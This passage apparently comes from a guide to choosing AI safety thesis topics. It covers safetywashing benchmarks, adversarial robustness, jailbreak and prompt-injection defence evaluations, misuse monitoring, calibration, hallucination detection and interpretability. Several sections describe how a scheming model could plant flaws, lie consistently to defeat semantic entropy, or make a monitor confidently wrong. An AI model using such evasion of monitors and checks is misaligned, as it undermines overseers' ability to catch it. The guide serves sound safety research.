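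Another example from Hendrycks and Mazeika is a method for finding trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They hope the research will help detect a future AI system that behaves well until it is ready to act against people. They concede that it may be irrelevant if the triggers in today's experiments look very different from real hidden behaviour. A student should try to write a similar concession about her own project, because doing so identifies the assumption most likely to make the project fail.

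The form's weakness is that an enthusiastic author can always find an indirect effect. An author could claim that nearly any paper with "safety" in its title improves safety culture. One remedy is to break the path from the research to lower risk into links and guess how likely each is to hold. If five independent links each have a 70 per cent chance of holding, the whole path has a 17 per cent chance. This calculation is too pessimistic for a topic that could help by several separate routes, but it does require the student to identify the link she doubts most.

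### Check whether progress is only capability progress

A path can be sound and still lead to something that larger models would have achieved without the student. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, call it safetywashing when people present such gains as safety research. They tested existing safety benchmarks for it in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
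2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, and a model's position along it became its capability score.
3. They ran each safety benchmark on the same models and arranged the results so that a higher score always meant safer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores, which compares how the two rank the models. A result of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other.

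Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. They also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, and the results were mostly similar.

| Topic | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | RMS calibration error, language models | 20.1 |
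| Calibration | RMS calibration error, vision models | 15.2 |
| Calibration | Brier score, language models | 95.5 |
| Calibration | Brier score, vision models | 98.5 |
| Robustness | ANLI (text questions chosen to fool older models) | 81.5 |
| Robustness | ImageNet-A (naturally confusing photographs) | 97.9 |
| Robustness | PGD (tiny image changes computed to cause errors) | −41.8 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 |
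| Fairness | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.5 |
| Fairness | Discrim-Eval (decisions on loans, transplants and so on) | 33.2 |
| Alignment training | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 77.7 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.2 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| Dangerous capabilities | WMDP (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | −87.5 |

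*For calibration and the vision tests, the comparison is with ordinary accuracy instead of the combined capability score.*

Only some kinds of robustness improve as models become more capable. More capable models do better on ANLI and ImageNet-A, so the next release may overtake a student's work on those benchmarks. They do no better against jailbreaks or computed attacks. Sycophancy gets worse as models become more capable, so it is a better thesis topic if that trend has continued.

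Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. Let c be the confidence that a model reports and p(c) the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. The Brier score for its chosen answers then splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c))

The first part is calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part shrinks as the model's answers become reliably correct.

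A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always reports 99 per cent confidence is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model has a much better score. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but call it highly misleading across models. They recommend RMS error in both cases.

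A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark worth improving, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The 40 per cent threshold also isn't very reliable with so few models. If all 26 chat models went into the first calibration figure, its approximate 95 per cent interval runs from about −20 to 55 per cent. The similar result for vision models makes the calibration result more believable.

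A high correlation can mislead too. GPQA is a set of hard questions meant for experiments on whether people can get true answers from a model that knows more than they do. An oversight researcher would measure how often the person ends up with the right answer. Ren and colleagues measured how often the model answered correctly, which shows that GPQA tests capability but not that oversight research is capability research. They fairly criticize researchers who use the word "oversight" for methods that mainly improve mathematics scores.

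The method also needs a benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because those topics had no well-established benchmarks, and they didn't test scheming directly. The student could use their results for her calibration proposal but not for the alternative. She should also rerun the calculation on current models, because Ren and colleagues used open models from 2024 or earlier and recommend checking again as training methods change.

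For a student's own thesis, a simpler check from Hendrycks and Mazeika is more informative. She applies her method to a model and measures the effect on both safety and capability. If only the safety measure improves, she has achieved something that using a larger model would not have achieved.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, and both papers start from the idea that safety research should be separable from capabilities research. A topic that passes this test and the previous one therefore hasn't convinced two independent sets of judges. Ren and colleagues distrust long verbal arguments about what will help with safety, though, and the form requires one. A student needs that argument as well as the correlations, because correlations can't show whether a catastrophe is at stake.

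### Compare the result with expert opinion

A student who has applied these tests alone may have convinced herself of a connection that isn't there. She can compare her judgment with the ratings in *Expert Survey* (2025), for which O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics.

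O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each question.

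| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
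| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
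| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The bottom two areas are mathematical theories of how training works. All six fairness areas are missing because too few people rated them, so their absence is not evidence about their value. Interpretability areas rank far apart, with practical validation 13th and the analysis of individual features and circuits (the small parts of a network that carry out particular computations) 60th, so a student who hears that experts favour interpretability needs to know which kind they mean.

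Scheming ranks third in the survey but has only 34 papers at the main conferences. On that evidence, the student's risky proposal is both valuable and neglected. The survey has no score for neglect or for the chance that one doctoral student, with far less than $10 million, will get a result.

The ranks are much less precise than they look, because only four people rated uncertainty quantification. If one of them had scored it a point higher on both questions, it would have tied for 19th place, while a point lower on both would have put it 50th. Different people also rated different areas, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly researchers who had written leading papers in each area and asked them to rate what they knew. Many were therefore probably judging their own field.

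The threshold for severe harm is also a problem because a single airliner crash can kill more than 100 people. An expert could therefore call an area important without thinking it had anything to do with human extinction. This probably favors topics such as calibration, which could prevent ordinary accidents, over scheming.

### A calibration project put through the tests

Suppose the student wants to calibrate a coding agent, an AI system that changes software on its own. A small add-on would estimate the chance that each change is correct, and engineers would review the changes with the lowest estimates. She wants to know whether the estimates stay accurate in programming languages missing from the add-on's training data.

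She might give the project 2 for helpfulness, because any company that sells coding agents would pay for the add-on. She could give it 5 for educational value, since she would learn how people supervise agents in practice, and perhaps 2 for neglect. In a list of research areas, Hendrycks gives this kind of work two dots out of three for importance, two for tractability and one for neglect, noting that many people already work on it. He describes calibration in the face of adversaries as highly neglected.

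The first part of the path to reduced risk is plausible. Hendrycks compares calibrated models to a chemical plant with accurate dials, because operators who can't trust the dials stop looking at them and miss the warnings. For her work to reduce risk, the estimates have to stay accurate on unfamiliar code, companies have to install the add-on, engineers have to act on what it reports, and the most dangerous changes have to be among those with low estimates.

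That last link holds for honest mistakes but may well fail for scheming. An agent that plants a flaw on purpose may confidently write clean code around it, and the add-on could rate the change as very likely correct. So the project as it stands might prevent a serious accident, but it would do little about a model that deceives its overseers.

She could change the project by instructing a second model, before she tests the add-on, to hide flaws in some of its changes and make them look safe. If the add-on estimates an average 90 per cent chance that those changes are correct, but only 40 per cent are, she has found a failure that matters for scheming. If the estimates are accurate, she has some evidence that her method works against an adversary, though a model instructed to cheat may behave differently from one that cheats for its own reasons. She might now raise helpfulness to 4 and neglect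 to 6, and she would still have a calibration paper.

For the capability check, she would keep the coding agent fixed. If the add-on cuts the RMS calibration error from 0.20 to 0.08 while the share of correct changes stays at 62 per cent, only calibration has improved. If she instead retrained the agent and the share rose to 75 per cent, she would need to separate better calibration from better programming, and a lower Brier score wouldn't be enough because either could lower it.

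In the expert ranking, the project falls in the 35th-place area if she calls it uncertainty quantification and in the 4th-place area if she calls it oversight of AI agents. She will be tempted to choose the second label, particularly in a grant application, which Ren and colleagues name as one of the places where safetywashing starts. She could instead show the proposal, without a label, to two people who work on scheming and ask them which area they would put it in.

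## Adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimation

The student borrows a method from adversarial robustness when she has a second model hide flaws from her add-on. Researchers in that field test how a system performs against someone trying to make it fail, while most researchers in uncertainty estimation measure its average performance. The difference matters for both topics because a scheming model would choose when to fail.

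### Training against an attacker

In 2013 researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a model labels correctly with 88 per cent confidence. After changes that a person can hardly see, the same model labels it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence.

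To defend a model, a researcher first has to specify which attacks count. This specification, called the threat model, covers what the attacker wants, knows about the system, and may change. In the usual threat model for small images, the attacker wants the model to give any wrong label, has complete access to the model, and may change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the threat model into a training objective:

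min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L gets larger as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ from S, the set of changes the threat model allows.

Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. It first looks for the change that raises the loss most, taking small steps that increase the loss and returning to the nearest point in S whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. If the loss ended up small for every change in S, no permitted attack could succeed.

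The search finds a strong attack but does not prove that it is the strongest, so the guarantee depends on experiments. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which suggests that this method would not find much stronger attacks. Their model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 46 per cent of images correctly under attack. The objective does not protect against changes outside S, such as a different colour balance or a sticker on a road sign.

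### Why the papers piled up

The fixed threat model gave thousands of researchers the same problem and a single number to improve. CIFAR-10 images are small enough for a university's computers, and researchers can attack a classifier with the same gradient calculation they use to train it. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence for images works. A student could therefore publish a defence with a higher score, or an attack that lowered the score of someone else's defence.

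Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university's automated continuation of the list added another 2,806 by the start of September 2026, about 240 a month. The lists cover more than image classifiers, but Carlini says he and his colleagues studied image classifiers more than anything else.

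In their February position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report that later evaluations found most heuristic defences (those without a mathematical guarantee) to be flawed. The evaluators often needed only standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. Researchers who designed attacks for specific defences got past more than 50 that leading venues had published.

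Carlini gives an example from a paper at a top computer security conference. The defended model was 92 per cent accurate on ordinary images and about 100 per cent accurate under the paper's own attack. The increase should have worried the authors, since a working attack lowers accuracy. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

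The defences that survived have made slow progress. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones:

| Images and largest allowed change | Robust models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total distance | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
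| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The most robust model in the first row is 75.28 per cent accurate under attack, up from 46 per cent in 2017. It is 93.6 per cent accurate on unaltered images, about six points below the best ordinary model. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness rarely report this loss of accuracy, although a company deciding whether to use such a model would want to know about it.

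Carlini's plot of the CIFAR-10 record shows steady gains up to 2020, then a plateau. One reason may be that part of the benchmark is unsolvable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model that scored 73.71 per cent and failed on 2,629 altered images. People's answers suggested that 727 of these images were invalid, so more than a quarter of the model's errors may be poor evidence of how robust it is. The researchers extrapolated from smaller training runs and concluded that even unlimited computing power would not solve the benchmark.

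A student who joined this field now would find clear rules and experiments that need little compute, but the record on CIFAR-10 is hard to beat. She would also struggle to argue that raising it by another half a point makes a catastrophe less likely.

### What carried over to language models

Robustness research's most useful contribution to other fields has been the rule that anyone who proposes a defence should try to break it with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out principles for rigorous testing of this kind. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models. It cites a defence that failed every time, on both of its released models, after two researchers made three changes to the attack used in its original evaluation.

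Schwinn and colleagues warned that work on language models could repeat the cycle of flawed defences and belated corrections, with more at stake. Eight months later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12.

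This supports the warning. Schwinn and colleagues had doubted that outsiders would break language-model defences as they had broken image defences, because the work takes far more resources. Nasr and colleagues did break them, but their team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A student without such collaborators may be able to break one or two defences well, but probably not a dozen.

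Much of the technique developed for images didn't carry over to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, which is still unsolved. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong, but researchers disagree about which text counts as harmful and often ask another model to judge. Attackers can write anything in a prompt, whereas an altered image has to stay close to the original. Text is also discrete, so an algorithm can't improve an attack through the small, continuous changes that work on images. People still found the worst failures more reliably than automated searches did.

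Researchers also lose a basic sanity check when they move from image classifiers to language models. If an attacker may change an image without limit, every classifier should fail, because the attacker can swap in a different picture. If a defence survives such an attack, its evaluation must be flawed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

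Rando and colleagues also give counterarguments to their own pessimism. The field may have started to work on the real security problem instead of a toy version. Preventing jailbreaks might also be easier in one respect than defending an image classifier, since a language model has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas the classifier has to give the right label for each picture. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they think most of this progress is against typical attacks, with little change in the worst case.

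*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports campaigns of 50,000 automated attempts that disguised harmful requests, of which at most 0.2 per cent succeeded. An adaptive search succeeded about 5 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 9 per cent against the newer Fable 5.1. Much of that gap arose because Fable 5.1 refused fewer requests, but it also did worse against persuasion among the requests it answered. A safety result for one version may therefore not hold for the next.

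*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists robustness among the unsolved problems, and calls for guidance on how evidence about robustness should affect a decision to accept a risk. A 5 per cent attack success rate could be tolerable if the attacks produce rude jokes, but disastrous if they produce help with a weapon.

### Do safeguards against misuse need robust models?

Jailbreaks are the most direct link between robustness and catastrophe, because someone could use a capable model to cause mass harm if its refusals fail. Aidan O'Gara made this argument in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). He limited it to models that people can access only through a company's service, since anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

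One reply to O'Gara, which became Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, was that a company can do without a robust model if it watches its users. Suppose that a dangerous project takes 100 requests, and that people review the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of all traffic. Even if the monitor flags each dangerous request with a probability of only 5 per cent, the chance that it flags at least one is

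1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent.

The company could then close the account and call the police.

This calculation treats the 100 requests as independent. If an attacker finds a way to phrase requests that the monitor never flags, the chance of detection could stay near zero no matter how many requests they send. O'Gara replied that better robustness would make monitoring cheaper and more reliable, and the two sides' positions ended up fairly close. Either way, a company needs someone who can find its monitor's weaknesses by attacking it before a criminal does.

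Google's researchers already treat monitoring as a robustness problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and places jailbreaks in the same tradition as adversarial images. The researchers wanted the probes to keep working on prompts far longer than usual, a robustness requirement that would not have come up with CIFAR-10.

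### Overseers that a model could fool

Another argument for robustness, separate from misuse by human attackers, concerns the models that developers use to train and check other models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on a helper, such as a reward model that scores the system's answers in place of a person, and that these plans fail if the main system can exploit errors in the helper.

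Ordinary accuracy offers little protection here. A reward model might score 9,990 out of 10,000 possible answers correctly but give top marks to the other ten, which are terrible. A randomly chosen answer would be one of those ten only once in a thousand tries. But training pushes the main system towards whatever gets top marks, so it may well settle on those ten. This can happen without any hostile intent in the main system, because the training process plays the role of the attacker, much like the inner search in Mądry and colleagues' formula.

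FAR.AI's researchers subjectively rated the risk of exploitation as high for training on a learned reward model and for scalable oversight. They rated it as low to medium for imitating human examples, where training doesn't push the system to find a scorer's mistakes, and for tools that only audit a finished model. They also gave subjective probabilities that somebody solves robustness before transformative AI (20 per cent), afterwards (45 per cent) or never (35 per cent). They count robustness as solved if no one can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

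Their best evidence that greater capability won't fix the problem comes from Go. They trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. A later adversary still won 76 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Go is only one game, but Go programs train by playing against opponents, so one might have expected them to be unusually hard to exploit.

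None of this makes a strong case for a thesis on image perturbations. FAR.AI's researchers call robustness a crowded area with modest progress, and they were more excited about fault-tolerant alignment, which assumes that helper systems have weaknesses and limits the damage. For example, a developer could keep the main system from querying its auditors, or use several different kinds of helper so that one trick is less likely to fool them all. Carlini similarly advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that requires solving adversarial examples first.

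O'Gara wanted more people to work on robustness, but he said in the discussion of his post that it should make up no more than 5 or 10 per cent of the research by people focused on AI safety. He expected the field to grow to 10,000 people, which would put 500 to 1,000 of them on robustness. He stressed that he wasn't calling robustness the best choice for any particular person.

These views conflict less than they seem to. FAR.AI argues that alignment badly needs robust overseers, while O'Gara's percentage concerns how many safety researchers should work on them when thousands of other researchers already work on robustness. Critch similarly gave robustness a low score on the assumption that companies would fund the work anyway. Companies have an obvious reason to fund defences against embarrassing jailbreaks, but it is less clear that they will fund an overseer that can withstand years of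 pressure from a more capable model.

A student could work on that without leaving mainstream research. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies both reward models and systems that rank search results, because both score text and an attacker can manipulate either one. A search company would care about the findings on ranking, and FAR.AI's worry applies to the reward models.

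### Measuring calibration

Uncertainty estimation starts from a less hostile picture, in which a model makes honest mistakes and people want to know when. A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. Researchers can't check this at every possible level of confidence, so they sort answers into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

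ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose that a medical model answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. The top row contributes 7.5 of those points, and its errors would probably cause most of the harm in a hospital too, since doctors are least likely to check answers given with 95 per cent confidence.

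A model's confidence can be useless even when its ECE is low. The model got 73 questions right, so if it had reported 73 per cent confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped a doctor decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A model that always reported 73 per cent would have an AUROC of 50 per cent, no better than assigning confidence at random.

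Uncertainty estimation suits a student who needs papers, partly because a simple correction works so well. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that large image classifiers were often badly overconfident. They corrected this by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen using a separate set of labelled examples, before converting the scores to probabilities. The correction never changes which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. A student can test an idea like this in an afternoon with an existing model, and each new kind of model is a reason to repeat the test.

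How well the constant works depends on the examples used to choose it. If a hospital chooses it using adult patients and then uses the model on children, the reported confidence may be wrong again, and nothing in the output will show it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and invented answers

Out-of-distribution detection aims to provide that warning by scoring how much an input differs from the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel used a simple score, the model's confidence in its top answer. To test a detector, a researcher trains a classifier on one set of images, mixes in images from another set, and measures how well the score separates them. Like accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, the result is a single number that researchers can use to compare methods on a fixed benchmark.

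Testing whether an input falls outside the training data makes less sense for a language model. Rando and colleagues note that these models are trained on nearly the whole internet, with no clear line between what is inside the training data and what is outside. They were writing about privacy and removing knowledge from models, but the same problem applies here. A question about an obscure drug may resemble thousands of training documents, none of which contains the answer. It is often more useful to test whether the model is making the answer up.

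Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, offered a way to test for one kind of invention. They looked for confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone asks the same question again. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
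2. Group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

Suppose a model answers a question about a drug ten times, and each group's p is estimated as its share of the answers. If six answers name one target, three name another and one names a third, the semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten name the same target in different words, it is zero. In that case, an entropy that treated every wording as a different answer would be ln 10, or about 2.3, and would wrongly make the model look very unsure.

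Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, it still ranks the wrong one as safer about a fifth of the time. It also multiplies the compute used for each question by the number of answers sampled.

Models also differ in how often they guess when they could decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models factual questions. It takes the questions that a model doesn't get right and calculates the percentage that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. A model that never declines scores 100 per cent, even if it gets only one question wrong.

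Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, but it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 50 per cent of the rest is wrong on 5 per cent of all questions. A model that answers only 40 per cent correctly and gives wrong answers to 10 per cent of the rest is wrong on 6 per cent. The first model scores far worse on the firm's measure but would mislead its users slightly less often.

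Whether a model should guess depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With no penalty, it should always guess. With k = 1 it needs better than even odds, and with k = 9 it needs more than 90 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests don't penalise wrong answers and so teach models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

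If they are right, how often a model guesses depends heavily on what companies reward. A student who spends three years getting an open model to say "I don't know" could find that a company achieves the same effect by changing a scoring rule. She has more to contribute on tasks whose answers are hard to score, such as a long software change or a research plan.

### A model that knows the answer

All these methods are designed to detect ignorance, but a scheming model may not be ignorant. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude models that lie in pursuit of a reward and models that have learned a falsehood from their training data. If a model lies by giving the same false answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, so the method would rate that answer as one of the model's most reliable.

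Calibration can also fail completely as a check against sabotage. Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes to a company's software and reports 99 per cent confidence in each. If 990 are correct, its calibration is perfect. But calibration is an average over many answers, so it doesn't depend on which ten are wrong. They could be harmless typing errors or security holes that the model added deliberately.

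Better uncertainty estimates could still help a monitor that reads another model's work. If the monitor can estimate when its own judgement is unreliable, it can pass those cases to a person, even if the other model is dishonest about its confidence. But a scheming model would then have a reason to write work that makes the monitor confidently wrong, which brings back FAR.AI's problem. The student's revised project tests for this by having a second model try to fool her add-on, and a good average score would no longer be enough.

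### Skills that outlast the thesis

A student who finishes a good robustness thesis can write down a threat model, try seriously to break her own work, and recognize an evaluation that proves nothing. She could use those skills on monitors, reward models or a company's safeguards, and in ordinary computer security. She will have more to learn if all her attacks rely on small changes to pixels, because many of the best attacks on language models have come from human ingenuity. Including at least one chapter on text in the thesis would help her prepare.

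To do that chapter on a university budget, Schwinn and colleagues recommend small open models and narrow goals that a program can check, such as whether an attack gets a model to reveal a key it has learned to withhold. They think academics are well placed to test safety claims because, unlike companies, they don't have to balance robustness against a product's usefulness. They concede that results from simple settings may not reflect how real attackers get around a whole system, and may go out of date as models improve.

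A thesis on uncertainty estimation teaches a student to judge how far to trust a test result. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent test cases, she will know that its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, she would need about 3,000 cases without a miss. She could also decide how confident a system must be to proceed without asking a person, and work out how many reviewers that would require. Before relying on the 0.1 per cent limit, though, she would have to ask who chose the 3,000 cases and whether a model trying to get past the monitor would have chosen different ones.

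## Interpretability methods and tools

A scheming model can control what it writes, but it may have much less control over the numbers it computes to produce that text. If people could read those numbers reliably, they could catch a model that behaves well only because it has detected a test. Interpretability can therefore look like a core safety problem, though researchers use the same methods to study how a model handles grammar, and some people who worry about AI catastrophe consider the field an appealing distraction.

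Interpretability is the hardest of the adjacent topics to classify. Critch gave it a high score for helpfulness, but Dan Hendrycks, in his essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), advised planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. This branch tries to reverse-engineer a model, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

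### Probes and activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation.

Probes read these activations. Suppose the student wants to know whether a model can tell a safety test from an ordinary request. She collects several hundred examples of each, runs the model on them, and saves the activation h at the last token from one layer. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that

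p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for tests and close to 0 for ordinary requests, and checks it on examples she held back. This is ordinary logistic regression, and once she has the activations it runs on a laptop.

If the probe works, the activation contains the information, but the model may never use it. The probe may also have learned something simpler, for example that the tests were longer than the ordinary requests.

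Activation patching checks what the model uses. Researchers run the model on two similar prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how far the answer moves. Take "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose D is 4 on the French prompt and −4 on the Italian one. If copying a component's activation from the French run into the Italian run raises D to 2, that component restores

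(2 − (−4)) ÷ (4 − (−4)) = 75 per cent

of the difference. Repeating this for every component gives a map of the circuit that performs the task.

Even a good result may explain only one step of a model's computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads, components that help a model continue ABABA with B by finding an earlier A and picking out the token that came after it. A full explanation would also need to cover how the model detects that the sequence repeats.

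### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who use probes or patching experiments have to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a model's concepts without that help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them.

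A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each activation h as a combination of a few items from a very long list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Each entry of f measures how strongly one feature is active, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The second line reconstructs the activation from the features. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity, scaled by λ. Training also fixes the length of each column of W₂, because otherwise shrinking f and enlarging W₂ could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

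With λ = 0.01, a description with a squared error of 0.20 and a total activity of 10 has a loss of 0.30. A more accurate description, with an error of 0.10 but an activity of 30, has a loss of 0.40, so training pushes toward the less accurate one. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k largest features, but they are still trained to reconstruct accurately.

Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask another language model to do so. For example, one feature might respond to mentions of living rooms. The loss does not reward a feature for matching a concept that the model uses.

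### Tool-building in a university

A thesis on interpretability tools might produce an open library for saving and replacing activations, a website for browsing features, or a benchmark that tests whether other people's methods work. Neuronpedia (2026) is one such website, where the public can look up what researchers think an activation means and submit tools they have trained.

The work suits a university because small models are enough for many papers. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used free autoencoders that other groups had trained for models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Both lead authors were then at MIT. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues put the cost of investigating one odd model behaviour at $1 to $2, and found that a cheaper investigating model could do it for less than a tenth of that.

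Results also come quickly. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). But the team holds work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because the findings may be quirks that don't carry over to larger models. The experiments a student can most easily afford are therefore the ones a safety team is most likely to discount.

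### The reassessment of 2025

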